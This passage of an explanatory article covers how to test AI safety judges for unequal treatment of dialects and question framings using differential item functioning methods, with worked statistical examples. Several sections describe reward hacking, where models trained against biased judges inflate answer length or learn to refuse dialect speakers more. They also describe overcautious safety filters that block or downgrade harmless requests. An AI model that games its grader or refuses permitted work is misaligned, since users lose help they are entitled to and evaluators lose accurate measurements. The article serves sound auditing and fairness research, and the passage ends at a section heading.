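# Testing automated AI safety judges for unequal treatment of question framings and populations

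## Automated safety judges and what counts as unequal judging

A safety judge is a language model or trained classifier that assesses how safe a prompt, a response or a social media post is. Its verdict on each case is a label, such as "unsafe", or a score against a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. AI companies and researchers rely on such judges because expert reviewers are slow and expensive. Some judges are classifiers trained specifically for this task, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Others are general-purpose large language models (LLMs) with grading instructions in the prompt, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge. In healthcare alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 that used this approach.

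A safety judge can be right most of the time and still err more often on one group of people than on another. It might flag harmless posts in one dialect more often than equally harmless posts in another, or pass bad medical advice more often when the question was in Hindi. Exam boards faced the same problem long before language models existed, because they had to check whether questions were unfair to some students. They developed statistical methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF), which is a difference between groups in the chance of a given outcome among cases of equal merit. For a safety judge, a DIF analysis checks whether equally safe cases from different groups are equally likely to be flagged.

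### Three uses of a verdict

How much an unequal verdict matters depends on what happens to it next.

In a benchmark, researchers send a fixed set of risky prompts to an AI system, pass the responses to a judge and report the share that the judge calls unsafe. A false alarm (a safe response judged unsafe) makes the system look more dangerous than it is, and a missed harm (an unsafe response judged safe) makes it look safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from tests in which an attacker tries to trick a model into harmful output. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, so a new attack could appear stronger only because it set off more false alarms. The same errors can distort comparisons between populations. If the judge raises more false alarms on Hindi responses, the benchmark will make the system look less safe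 in Hindi, and its developer will look for the fault in the system instead of the judge.

A live filter affects users directly. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, its safeguards automatically sent certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A false alarm therefore leaves an innocent user with a worse answer. On one test of AI agents, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. By August, Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

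Those false alarms can fall unevenly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier Anthropic filter, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That filter would probably block a working chemist's harmless questions more often than a school pupil's. Identity groups can be affected too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, explains that words for marginalised groups often appear in abusive text in the training data, so classifiers learn to flag neutral or supportive comments that contain them.

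The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. Training increases the sum, and can do this by raising the bias term alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions with the same rubric under five different judges. Its scores on a medical benchmark ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 without training. Training with several of the judges also made the answers longer. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before training.

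Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a common training method that compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. Under GRPO, a judge's bias against a group reaches the trained model only if it affects some of those responses more than others. If the judge takes one point off every response to a question in African American English, the deduction cancels out. But if it takes a point off only when the response itself uses the dialect, or only when the response answers such a question instead of refusing, the model will learn to drop the dialect or to refuse those users more often.

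Bias of that second kind is a realistic worry. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models, which are classifiers trained to score responses for this purpose, on pairs of responses in two versions of English. Some models gave the higher score to a different response when the text was in African American Language, and many of these failures concerned harmlessness or helpfulness.

### From question to verdict

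In a hypothetical case, a man writes in African American English that he has taken a double dose of his blood-pressure tablets, and asks whether he should skip the next dose. The answering model (the AI system whose responses the judge grades) replies. Software then puts his question and the reply into the judge's prompt, along with instructions on what counts as unsafe and which labels to use, and the judge returns "unsafe".

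A judge can give several verdicts on one exchange. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave their judges two separate prompts. One asked whether the user's question was safe, unsafe or "dual-use", meaning open to both good and bad purposes. The other included both the question and the response, and asked six yes-or-no questions about the response, including whether it was a refusal, whether it was safe and whether it carried warnings. A risky question can get a safe response, and the man with the tablets could get an unsafe response to an innocent question.

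Suppose that over thousands of such exchanges, the judge flags 12% of responses to questions in African American English and 8% of those to questions in Standard American English. The four-percentage-point gap could have arisen in any of three places.

The differences may come from the questions. Perhaps the first sample contains more people who have taken an overdose, and replies to them can more easily be dangerous.

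Differences in flag rates may come from the responses rather than the judge. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave language models matched reasoning problems in both varieties of English, about 300 per condition, and models of every family and size did worse on the African American English version. If the answering model also gives worse medical advice in reply to that dialect, a judge should flag more of that advice.

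The judge may also cause unequal results if it gives different verdicts on exchanges whose questions are equally risky and whose responses are equally good. A question's dialect can influence the verdict even when every response is in standard English, because the judge's prompt includes the question. Yang found signs of uneven scoring in reward models, which gave isolated dialect words higher scores than standard ones but gave full passages in the dialect lower scores on some tasks and not on others.

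Only this last difference is a fault of the judge. Differences that start with the questions or the responses are real differences in what the judge is supposed to measure, which testing specialists call impact. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, separate impact from DIF on the principle that only comparable things should be compared. If the responses really were worse, adjusting the judge until it flagged both dialects at 8% would make it let through bad advice for the people who receive more of it.

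A judge's overall strictness is separate from whether it judges unequally. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six language models rate the same questions about automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Llama-3.3-70B rated 81% of them safe and Gemma-3-27B only 13%, mostly because Gemma chose "dual-use" instead. The two models have very different flagging thresholds, meaning how harmful a case must be before the judge flags it. People can disagree about which threshold is sensible, but a harsh threshold is not unequal if the judge applies it to everyone.

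People use "framing" to describe both how a user phrases a given request (directly, hypothetically, politely or covertly) and how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) study the wording of the instructions. They argue that verdicts should stay the same when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, should change when someone deliberately makes them stricter or more lenient, and should be inconsistent mainly on ambiguous cases. By their measure, some judges were about ten times as reliable as others.

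It helps to use the word "framing" only for the user's question, not for the judge's instructions. A question's framing varies from case to case, so it can define groups to compare. The instructions are normally the same for every case in a run. Rewording them shifts the flagging threshold for all cases at once, although the shift may be larger for one group than for another.

### How a good average hides a bad group

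Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts and reporting how often they agree. This overall rate can look good even when the judge does poorly on a small group. For example, a judge that is 95% accurate on 900 cases from one group and 65% accurate on 100 cases from another gets 855 and 65 right, so it is 92% accurate overall. The smaller group supplies a tenth of the cases but 35 of the 80 errors. If the judge did no better than a coin flip on that group, its overall accuracy would still be 90.5%.

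Accuracy also counts false alarms and missed unsafe responses together, although they do very different damage. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that take speech input refuse harmful requests, human annotators checked a language-model judge on 500 responses and agreed with it on 90.8%. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were safe responses that the judge had called unsafe, and only 3 went the other way. The judge had flagged harmless text because it touched on alarming topics. Nurses, survivors of violence and other groups with ordinary reasons to discuss those topics would presumably face far more of these false alarms than the average suggests.

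A judge can give highly consistent verdicts and still be bad at telling cases apart. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated responses about regulated advice and automated decisions into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. The judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts about 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, was 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When nearly every response gets the same label, nearly every pair of labels will match. A handful of cases can also swing alpha in such lopsided data, so the low value is better read as a lack of evidence that the judge is consistent than as proof that it is inconsistent.

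Reporting accuracy separately for each group reveals the 65% in the example above, but it can also suggest unequal treatment where there is none. In the *SARSteer* check, the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). Suppose it has these same error rates for two groups, but 90% of the first group's cases are safe and only 10% of the second's are. Its accuracy would be about 87.5% for the first group and 97.2% for the second, a gap of almost ten points, even though it treats equally safe cases the same in both groups. Comparing safe cases with safe cases and unsafe with unsafe removes the gap, and this is the basic step in a DIF analysis.

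### Differential item functioning in words

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, uses DIF to screen its exam questions. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), an ETS guide for non-specialists, states that DIF occurs when people in different groups who have about the same knowledge and skill perform in substantially different ways on a question, or item. The analyst picks a reference group as the baseline and a focal group to compare with it. The analyst then compares only people who are equally able according to a matching standard, which is some measure of knowledge, usually the total test score.

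Matching people on total score can substantially change which questions show a difference between groups. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, analyzes a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male test-takers. On eight questions, the raw gap between the sexes exceeded five percentage points. After matching, only two of those eight showed DIF large enough for ETS to class it as moderate. A third question, with a raw gap of just three points, also showed moderate DIF.

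To apply this to safety judges, one has to identify the parts of the evaluation. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe any such evaluation as having three parts: an object with some property, items that probe the property, and raters who apply the items. An essay exam has all three, and they correspond to the parts of safety judging as follows.

| Essay exam | Safety judging |
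|---|---|
| Examinee | Response or post |
| Question or marking criterion (the item) | Rubric criterion, such as "gives no dangerous advice" |
| Marker | Safety judge |
| Examinee's ability | True safety of the response or post |
| Total score, as matching standard | Expert label or other measure of true safety |
| Examinee's group | Dialect, stated identity or framing |

The comparison with multiple-choice tests is imperfect. Scoring those tests requires no judgment from a marker, so differential item functioning (DIF) is a property of the question. An automated judge's unequal verdict may come from the wording of one criterion or from the judge that applies it. If the judge is stricter toward one group than its general strictness predicts, the effect is called differential rater functioning.

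The matching standard is a bigger difficulty. On an exam, the total score can serve as the standard, as long as most of the questions are fair. Briggs notes that if every question were biased against the focal group, no score from the same test could be used to distinguish bias from a real difference in ability. The same problem arises when a judge marks one dialect down on every criterion, because matching responses on the judge's own total score hides the bias. The standard therefore has to come from outside the judge, usually from human experts, who do not always agree.

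DIF alone does not establish that a judge is biased. Zieky gives the example of a breast cancer question in a licensing exam for nurses, which women may find easier than equally able men. If all nurses ought to know the answer, the question is fair despite the difference, but it might not be fair in a test of general knowledge. Matching can also miss part of what an item measures. On a mathematics test made up mostly of algebra, the few geometry questions may show DIF because people with the same total score are matched on algebra but not on geometry. A similar problem would arise if a judge graded both dangerous content and missing warnings, but the expert labels used for matching covered only the content. Two groups of responses could then have identical labels but different numbers of warnings, and the judge would show DIF because it graded that difference correctly.

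## Computing differential item functioning from a judge's verdicts

To check a safety judge for DIF, an analyst needs to know three things about each case: the judge's verdict, the group that the case belongs to, and how safe the case really is. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a history of fairness research in testing and machine learning, traces the definition of DIF to Scheuneman, who introduced it for exam questions in 1979. For a verdict $V$, a group $G$ and a level of true safety $Q$, a judge without DIF meets the condition

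$$P(V=\text{unsafe}\mid Q=q,\,G=\text{focal}) = P(V=\text{unsafe}\mid Q=q,\,G=\text{reference}) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

If $Q$ has only two levels, safe and unsafe, this condition means that both groups have the same rates of false alarms and missed harm. Machine-learning researchers call this equalized odds.

### An example with three strata

Suppose a judge labels 800 responses as safe or unsafe. Half answer questions written in the reference group's dialect, and half answer questions written in the focal group's. Experts have sorted the responses into three strata by how harmful they are, and for now we assume the experts are right. The table shows how many responses the judge flagged as unsafe.

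| Stratum | Reference group | Focal group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 |
| Borderline | 40 of 100 (40%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 15 |
| Clearly harmful | 85 of 100 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 5 |
| All responses | 135 of 400 (33.75%) | 245 of 400 (61.25%) | 27.5 |

The overall gap of 27.5 percentage points is larger than the gap in any single stratum. The focal group has twice as many clearly harmful responses as the reference group and half as many clearly safe ones, so even a fair judge would flag its responses more often.

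### Splitting the raw gap by standardization

The standardization index gives the gap that would remain if both groups had the same mix of cases. Dorans and Holland explain that ETS uses this index to describe DIF and the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, covered below, to detect it. The index is the average of the gaps in the strata, weighted by the number of focal cases in each:

$$\text{STD} = \frac{\sum_k n_{Fk}\,(p_{Fk}-p_{Rk})}{\sum_k n_{Fk}}$$

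Here $n_{Fk}$ is the number of focal cases in stratum $k$, and $p_{Fk}$ and $p_{Rk}$ are the shares of focal and reference cases that the judge flags there. In the example this gives (100 × 5 + 100 × 15 + 200 × 5) / 400 = 7.5 points.

The other 20 points come from the mix of cases. If the judge had flagged the focal group's responses at the reference group's rates, it would have flagged 5 of the clearly safe ones, 40 of the borderline ones and 170 of the clearly harmful ones. The total would have been 215 of 400, or 53.75%, which is 20 points above the reference group's 33.75%. The judge actually flagged 245. Of the 30 extra flags, 5 were on clearly safe responses, 15 on borderline ones and 10 on clearly harmful ones.

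The index depends on the weight given to each stratum. Weighting by the focal group's cases measures the effect on the responses that this group receives. If most of those responses were borderline, the index would be closer to 15 points, even with no change in the judge's behaviour within each stratum.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Measured in percentage points, the same tendency can look small in one stratum and large in another, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher, respectively. Odds, the number of flagged cases divided by the number of unflagged ones, avoid this problem. For borderline responses, the odds of a flag are 40/60 = 0.67 in the reference group and 55/45 = 1.22 in the focal group, which is 1.83 times as high. The ratio is 2.11 for clearly safe responses and 1.59 for clearly harmful ones. The gaps of 5, 15 and 5 points correspond to fairly similar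 odds ratios.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines these ratios into one. Mantel and Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use on test questions. In each stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged reference cases, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for the focal group, and $N_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

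$$\hat\alpha_{MH} = \frac{\sum_k A_kD_k/N_k}{\sum_k B_kC_k/N_k}.$$

The next table gives both sums, the number of reference cases the judge would be expected to flag if there were no DIF, and the variance of that number. The significance test needs the last two quantities.

| Stratum | $A_kD_k/N_k$ | $B_kC_k/N_k$ | Expected $A_k$ | Variance of $A_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | 10 × 90 / 300 = 3.00 | 190 × 10 / 300 = 6.33 | 13.33 | 4.16 |
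| Borderline | 40 × 45 / 200 = 9.00 | 60 × 55 / 200 = 16.50 | 47.50 | 12.53 |
| Clearly harmful | 85 × 20 / 300 = 5.67 | 15 × 180 / 300 = 9.00 | 88.33 | 6.89 |
| Sum | 17.67 | 31.83 | 149.17 | 23.59 |

The odds ratio is 17.67 / 31.83 = 0.555, so the odds of a flag are 0.555 times as high for a reference response as for an equally harmful focal response. Equivalently, the focal group's odds are 1.80 times the reference group's.

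The expected number in a stratum is the reference group's share of all its flags. The judge flagged 20 clearly safe responses, and two thirds of the responses in that stratum belong to the reference group, so the expected number is 13.33. If $m_k$ is the number of flags in the stratum and $n_{Rk}$ and $n_{Fk}$ are the sizes of the two groups, the variance is $n_{Rk}n_{Fk}m_k(N_k-m_k)/[N_k^2(N_k-1)]$. The test statistic compares the observed and expected totals:

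$$\chi^2_{MH} = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k-\sum_k E(A_k)\right|-0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \text{Var}(A_k)} = \frac{(|135-149.17|-0.5)^2}{23.59} \approx 7.9$$

Subtracting 0.5 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. With one degree of freedom, the p-value is about 0.005, so a judge without DIF would produce a test statistic at least this large in about one sample in 200.

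### The size classes of the Educational Testing Service

With enough responses, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so ETS also grades DIF by size. It converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta, $\Delta = -2.35\ln\hat\alpha_{MH}$, which is zero when there is no DIF. In the example, $\Delta$ = −2.35 × ln 0.555 = 1.38. The positive sign means the judge flags the focal group more readily.

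*Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, a help page for the statistics program Winsteps, gives the class limits in logits, which are natural logarithms of odds. One logit equals 2.35 delta units. The table below converts the limits to delta units and odds ratios.

| Class | Size of $\Delta$, ignoring its sign | Odds ratio, higher group to lower | Statistical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 | Below 1.53 | Also includes larger values that do not differ significantly from 0 |
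| B, slight to moderate | 1 or more | 1.53 or more | Significantly different from 0, but does not qualify for C |
| C, moderate to large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | Significantly greater than 1 |

The example's judge is therefore in class B, but this classification is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$ runs from about 0.45 to 2.32, which covers sizes from all three classes. To reach class C with this many responses, the estimate would have to be nearly 2. A judge whose true DIF was exactly 1.5 would be placed in class C less than one time in five. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) likewise found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples.

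An alternative is to give a probability for each class. *An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach*, a report from ETS, does this by combining an item's own estimate with the spread of DIF across items. Using the example's data alone, and assuming every true size was equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are about 21% for a size below 1, 39% for 1 to 1.5, and 40% for above 1.5. An auditor who reported only "class B" would leave out the substantial chance that the true size is above 1.5.

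The classes also come from a setting where each item matters less. One class B question among 31 barely changes a student's total score, but a single verdict from a live filter can decide whether a user gets an answer. A class A result for a safety judge therefore doesn't show that the difference is harmless.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure summarises all strata in one odds ratio, which works well only if the ratio is similar in each stratum. Logistic regression provides a way to check this. Briggs credits Swaminathan and Rogers (1990) with showing that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a special case of logistic regression in which the matching variable is categorical.

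The analyst fits three models, each adding one term to the last. In the example, let $H$ be the harm level that the experts gave a response (−1 for clearly safe, 0 for borderline and 1 for clearly harmful), and let $G$ be 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Model 1:}\quad & \text{logit}\,P(\text{unsafe}) = \beta_0+\beta_1H\\
\text{Model 2:}\quad & \text{logit}\,P(\text{unsafe}) = \beta_0+\beta_1H+\beta_2G\\
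\text{Model 3:}\quad & \text{logit}\,P(\text{unsafe}) = \beta_0+\beta_1H+\beta_2G+\beta_3HG
\end{aligned}$$

If Model 2 fits significantly better than Model 1, the judge has uniform DIF, a gap of the same size in logits at every level of harm. If Model 3 fits significantly better than Model 2, the judge has non-uniform DIF, a gap that changes with the level of harm. The test statistic for each comparison is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the verdicts.

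In the example, adding the group term gives a chi-square of 8.4 (p = 0.004), and adding the interaction between group and harm gives only another 0.3 (p = 0.57), which is consistent with uniform DIF. The estimate of $\beta_2$ is 0.59 logits, or an odds ratio of 1.80, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result.

With uniform DIF of this kind, the judge has a lower flagging threshold for the focal group, so it raises more false alarms and misses fewer harmful responses for that group. It flags 10% of the focal group's clearly safe responses, compared with 5% of the reference group's, and misses 10% of the focal group's clearly harmful responses, compared with 15% of the reference group's. In a live filter, speakers of the focal dialect would lose more good answers, while speakers of the reference dialect would receive more dangerous ones. If $\beta_2$ were negative, these differences would reverse.

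Non-uniform DIF can give one group both more false alarms and more missed harms. Suppose a second judge treats the reference group as the first did but flags 20 of the 100 clearly safe focal responses, 40 of the 100 borderline ones and 140 of the 200 clearly harmful ones. The focal group then has a false-alarm rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the reference group, and a missed-harm rate of 30%, compared with 15%.

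The Mantel-Haenszel procedure detects no differential item functioning in this second judge. Both sums in the odds ratio come to 31.67, so the ratio is exactly 1, $\Delta$ is zero and the judge is in class A. The focal group's extra flags on safe responses cancel its missing flags on harmful ones. The standardization index is only −3.75 points, which looks like slight leniency toward the focal group. In the logistic regression, $\beta_2$ is also about zero, but the interaction term gives a chi-square of about 24. The judge's log-odds of flagging rise by 2.33 for each step in harm in the reference group, but by only 1.14 in the focal group.

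This judge is worse at telling safe from harmful responses in the focal group, as might happen if it interpreted the dialect poorly. Changing its threshold would not solve the problem, since lowering it would add false alarms and raising it would lead to more missed harm. An auditor who stops at the Mantel-Haenszel result could approve a judge that is much less accurate for one group.

### Comparing item parameters

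The methods so far match responses on a label from outside the judge. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates the level of harm from the judge's verdicts on many criteria, such as the separate lines of a rubric. A common model gives the probability that the judge marks a response as failing criterion $j$ as

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the response's harmfulness. The parameter $b_j$, called difficulty in testing, is the level of harm at which a failing mark has a 50% probability, so it is the judge's flagging threshold. The parameter $a_j$, called discrimination, is how steeply that probability rises around the threshold. A difference between groups in $b_j$ alone is uniform DIF, and a difference in $a_j$ is non-uniform DIF.

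When Model 2 from the example is rewritten in this form, the judge has even odds of flagging at 0.22 steps above borderline for the reference group and 0.04 steps below borderline for the focal group. Multiplying the difference, about 0.26 steps, by the slope of 2.24 gives the 0.59 logits, up to rounding.

Lord's test, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord described in 1980, compares the parameters directly. The analyst first estimates them separately in each group, then puts both sets on a common scale, and finally checks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. When only the thresholds can differ, the statistic is

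$$\chi^2_j = \frac{(\hat b_{Fj}-\hat b_{Rj})^2}{SE_{Fj}^2+SE_{Rj}^2},$$

with one degree of freedom. If the slopes can differ as well, the test compares both parameters at once and has two degrees of freedom. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used the threshold-only version to check a survey for DIF by race and gender, and reported the differences both in logits and on the ETS scale. That version can detect only uniform DIF.

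Linking, which puts both sets on a common scale, is essential because separate estimation usually fixes the average of $\theta$ at zero within each group. If the focal group's responses really are half a unit more harmful on average, a judge that applies the same thresholds to both groups will appear to have a threshold half a unit lower for the focal group on every criterion. Briggs describes the same effect in exams, where a real difference in ability can look like DIF on all the questions. Linking removes the shift, usually by relying on anchor items, which the analyst assumes to be free of DIF.

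The likelihood-ratio test is an alternative to Lord's test. The analyst fits one model in which a criterion has the same parameters in both groups and another in which they can differ, using the anchor items to put both groups on a common scale. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and its degrees of freedom are the number of parameters the second model frees.

*Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection* (Kondratek and Grudniewska, 2014) found in simulations that the Mantel-Haenszel test detected uniform DIF better than the likelihood-ratio test, which uses a more complex model.

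Because IRT methods estimate harm from the judge's verdicts, biased criteria can distort the matching. Analysts often refine the matching standard to correct for this. They remove the flagged items or model them separately, estimate $\theta$ again, and repeat until the same items are flagged twice in a row. Zwick found that refinement helps when most of the DIF favors the same group but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between the groups. She recommends refinement when the likely pattern is unknown. Refinement cannot help if the judge marks one group down on every criterion, because no fair criteria remain to serve as anchors.

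### Choosing a procedure for the data

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a good first test for safe-or-unsafe labels and a few expert strata. The standardization index gives the size of the gap in percentage points, and a logistic regression with an interaction term checks for non-uniform DIF. IRT methods are suitable when the judge grades each response on many criteria, and many-facet Rasch models extend them to several judges.

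With few strata, responses in the same stratum can still differ in severity. In the example, suppose the borderline responses are of two kinds, mild ones that the judge flags 20% of the time and serious ones that it flags 60% of the time, whichever group they come from. If half of the reference group's borderline responses are serious, the judge will flag 40% of them. If seven eighths of the focal group's are serious, it will flag 55%. A judge with no bias would therefore produce the rates in the table. Finer expert ratings would separate the two kinds, but would leave fewer cases in each stratum.

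Logistic regression can use finer ratings without grouping them into strata, although it then assumes a particular relationship between the rating and the verdict. For example, coding the three strata as −1, 0 and 1 assumes that the borderline stratum lies halfway between the other two in its effect on the log-odds. If that is doubtful, treating the strata as categories is safer.

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for harmfulness, analysts can replace the flag rates in the standardization index with average scores to get the standardized mean difference. If the focal group's average score were 0.1 higher in the clearly safe stratum, 0.4 higher in the borderline one and 0.1 higher in the clearly harmful one, the standardized mean difference would be 0.175 points, weighted by the example's focal-group mix. *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items* (Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo,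 1997) evaluates this and other measures for items with more than two score categories. *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, a guide to item-analysis software, lists the size classes for such items as AA, BB and CC.

Ordinal logistic regression tests the same kind of data for both types of DIF. It models the odds of a score of at least 2, at least 3 and so on, using the same group and interaction terms. The R package lordif combines this regression with an IRT estimate of $\theta$ and repeated refinement. Briggs notes that the package can also simulate data without DIF to set its own thresholds for flagging.

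When groups are small, narrow strata may also contain cases from only one group, or only a single case, and such strata add nothing to the Mantel-Haenszel result. The software guide recommends merging narrow strata into five or ten broader bands. Small groups can also cause problems for ordinary logistic regression, which can produce implausibly large estimates when a group or a level of harm almost perfectly predicts the verdict.

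An example of the latter comes from a test of 45 students. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) split the students at the median of their estimated ability, then checked for DIF between the two halves while controlling for ability. For one question, the estimated difference was 76.61 logits, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than 10³³. The paper concludes that the question may be biased, but a difference this large more probably means that the regression failed. The regression matched students on the same ability estimate that defined the groups, so no student in one half could be compared with a student of equal ability in the other. The equivalent mistake with a safety judge would be to form the groups from the safety ratings themselves.

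A ridge penalty, which pulls large coefficients toward zero, makes such estimates more stable. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used one to check HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for DIF between AI developers. Their examinees were language models, only 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They also ran the Mantel-Haenszel procedure with only three ability bands, and set the thresholds for both methods by simulating 5,000 sets of results without DIF. They doubted that such small groups could support separate IRT estimates.

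### Correcting for many tests

An audit that compares six dialects with a reference dialect on 20 rubric criteria involves 120 tests. Even if the judge had no DIF, about six of them would be significant at the 5% level. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study published by the American testing organisation ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be false. A stricter significance threshold would remove some false flags but also miss more real DIF.

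The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The Mantel-Haenszel result in the example has a p-value of 0.0049, so it would remain significant with ten tests, where the threshold is 0.005, but not with eleven.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni's correction because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of even one false finding. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/$m$. That result and all those before it count as findings. Suppose tests on five dialects give p-values of 0.0049, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results count as findings, whereas only the first would under Bonferroni's correction.

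Unlike either correction, simulation takes into account how results on different items vary together. Stewart and colleagues recorded the largest DIF statistic in each simulated data set and set the cutoff for every item at the value that only 5% of these maxima exceeded. This keeps the chance of any false flag in the whole set of items at about 5%, if the model behind the simulation is right.

The choice of cutoff greatly changed their results. Comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on 398 items, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure flagged 94 items when each had its own 5% cutoff, and 13 under the stricter one. The separate cutoffs would produce about 20 false flags by chance, so the 94 probably included real differences, but there was no way to tell which flags were real. In a second comparison, between models available only through their developers and models with openly published weights,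 the stricter cutoff reduced the flags from 41 to none. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, likewise argues that claims about judges' flaws should have to pass a test that accounts for all the comparisons made.

### Comparing human and AI scoring with aiDIF

DIF in a judge's verdicts may come from the judge, or human graders might have produced the same pattern. Hait (2026) built the R package *aiDIF* to distinguish these possibilities in essays and other educational assessments. The same calculation works for a safety rubric that both people and a judge have used.

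The package starts from four sets of IRT parameters, one for each combination of group and type of grader. For each criterion it compares the intercept $d$, the log-odds of a given score for a response at the zero point of the scale. The difference between the groups' intercepts is the DIF under that type of grader. The package then subtracts the human DIF from the AI DIF, and calls the result differential AI scoring bias (DASB):

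$$\text{DASB}_i = (d_{iF}^{AI}-d_{iF}^{human})-(d_{iR}^{AI}-d_{iR}^{human}) = \text{DIF}_i^{AI}-\text{DIF}_i^{human}$$

For example, suppose the intercepts for an "unsafe" mark are −1.0 for the reference group and −0.8 for the focal group under human graders, and −0.7 and 0.1 under the judge. The human DIF is 0.2 logits and the judge's is 0.8. The judge's intercept is higher than the human one by 0.3 for the reference group and by 0.9 for the focal group, so the DASB is 0.6. If the human DIF were also 0.8, the DASB would be zero because the judge would match the human pattern, whether or not that pattern was fair.

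*Introduction to aiDIF* (2026) explains how the package also sorts criteria into four categories. A criterion is "introduced" if it shows DIF only under AI scoring, "masked" if only under human scoring, "stable_dif" if under both, and "stable_clean" if under neither. These labels can mislead, since a criterion with p-values of 0.06 under human scoring and 0.04 under AI scoring would count as "introduced" although the two results are almost the same. The manual for the October release, Hait's *Package {aiDIF}* (2026), therefore advises using the DASB test to decide whether anything changed and the labels only to describe the pattern. The test has an optional Benjamini-Hochberg correction across criteria.

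Each of the four sets of parameters can have its own zero point, which is a familiar scaling problem. The package can assume that they already share a scale or estimate the common offset and remove it. In Hait's simulations, the AI's slopes were 0.8 times the human ones and the groups differed by half a standard deviation in true ability. Without the adjustment, the test found a nonexistent bias about 16% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The adjustment corrected the error rate.

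If people and the judge scored the same responses, the two sets of scores will usually be correlated. The package can account for this by repeatedly resampling the responses and re-estimating the parameters. Without this step, the test is generally too conservative and will miss some real differences.

The adjustment for scale assumes that most criteria are free of DASB. If the judge is harsher than people are toward one dialect by the same amount on every criterion, the package will treat the whole penalty as part of the offset and remove it. Detecting such a penalty requires a scale fixed in advance or an outside standard, such as the expert strata in the three-stratum example.

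## Choosing the standard that responses are matched on

In the 800-response example, experts sorted the responses into strata by harm. The raw gap of 27.5 percentage points fell to 7.5 when the analyst compared responses within each stratum, and different experts might have produced a different figure. A DIF analysis measures a judge's treatment of two groups only relative to a matching standard, so it will not detect a bias that the judge and the standard share.

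An auditor can match responses on the judge's own total score, other judges' verdicts or human labels. The auditor already has the judge's own scores, so is constantly tempted to do without human labels.

### The judge's own total score

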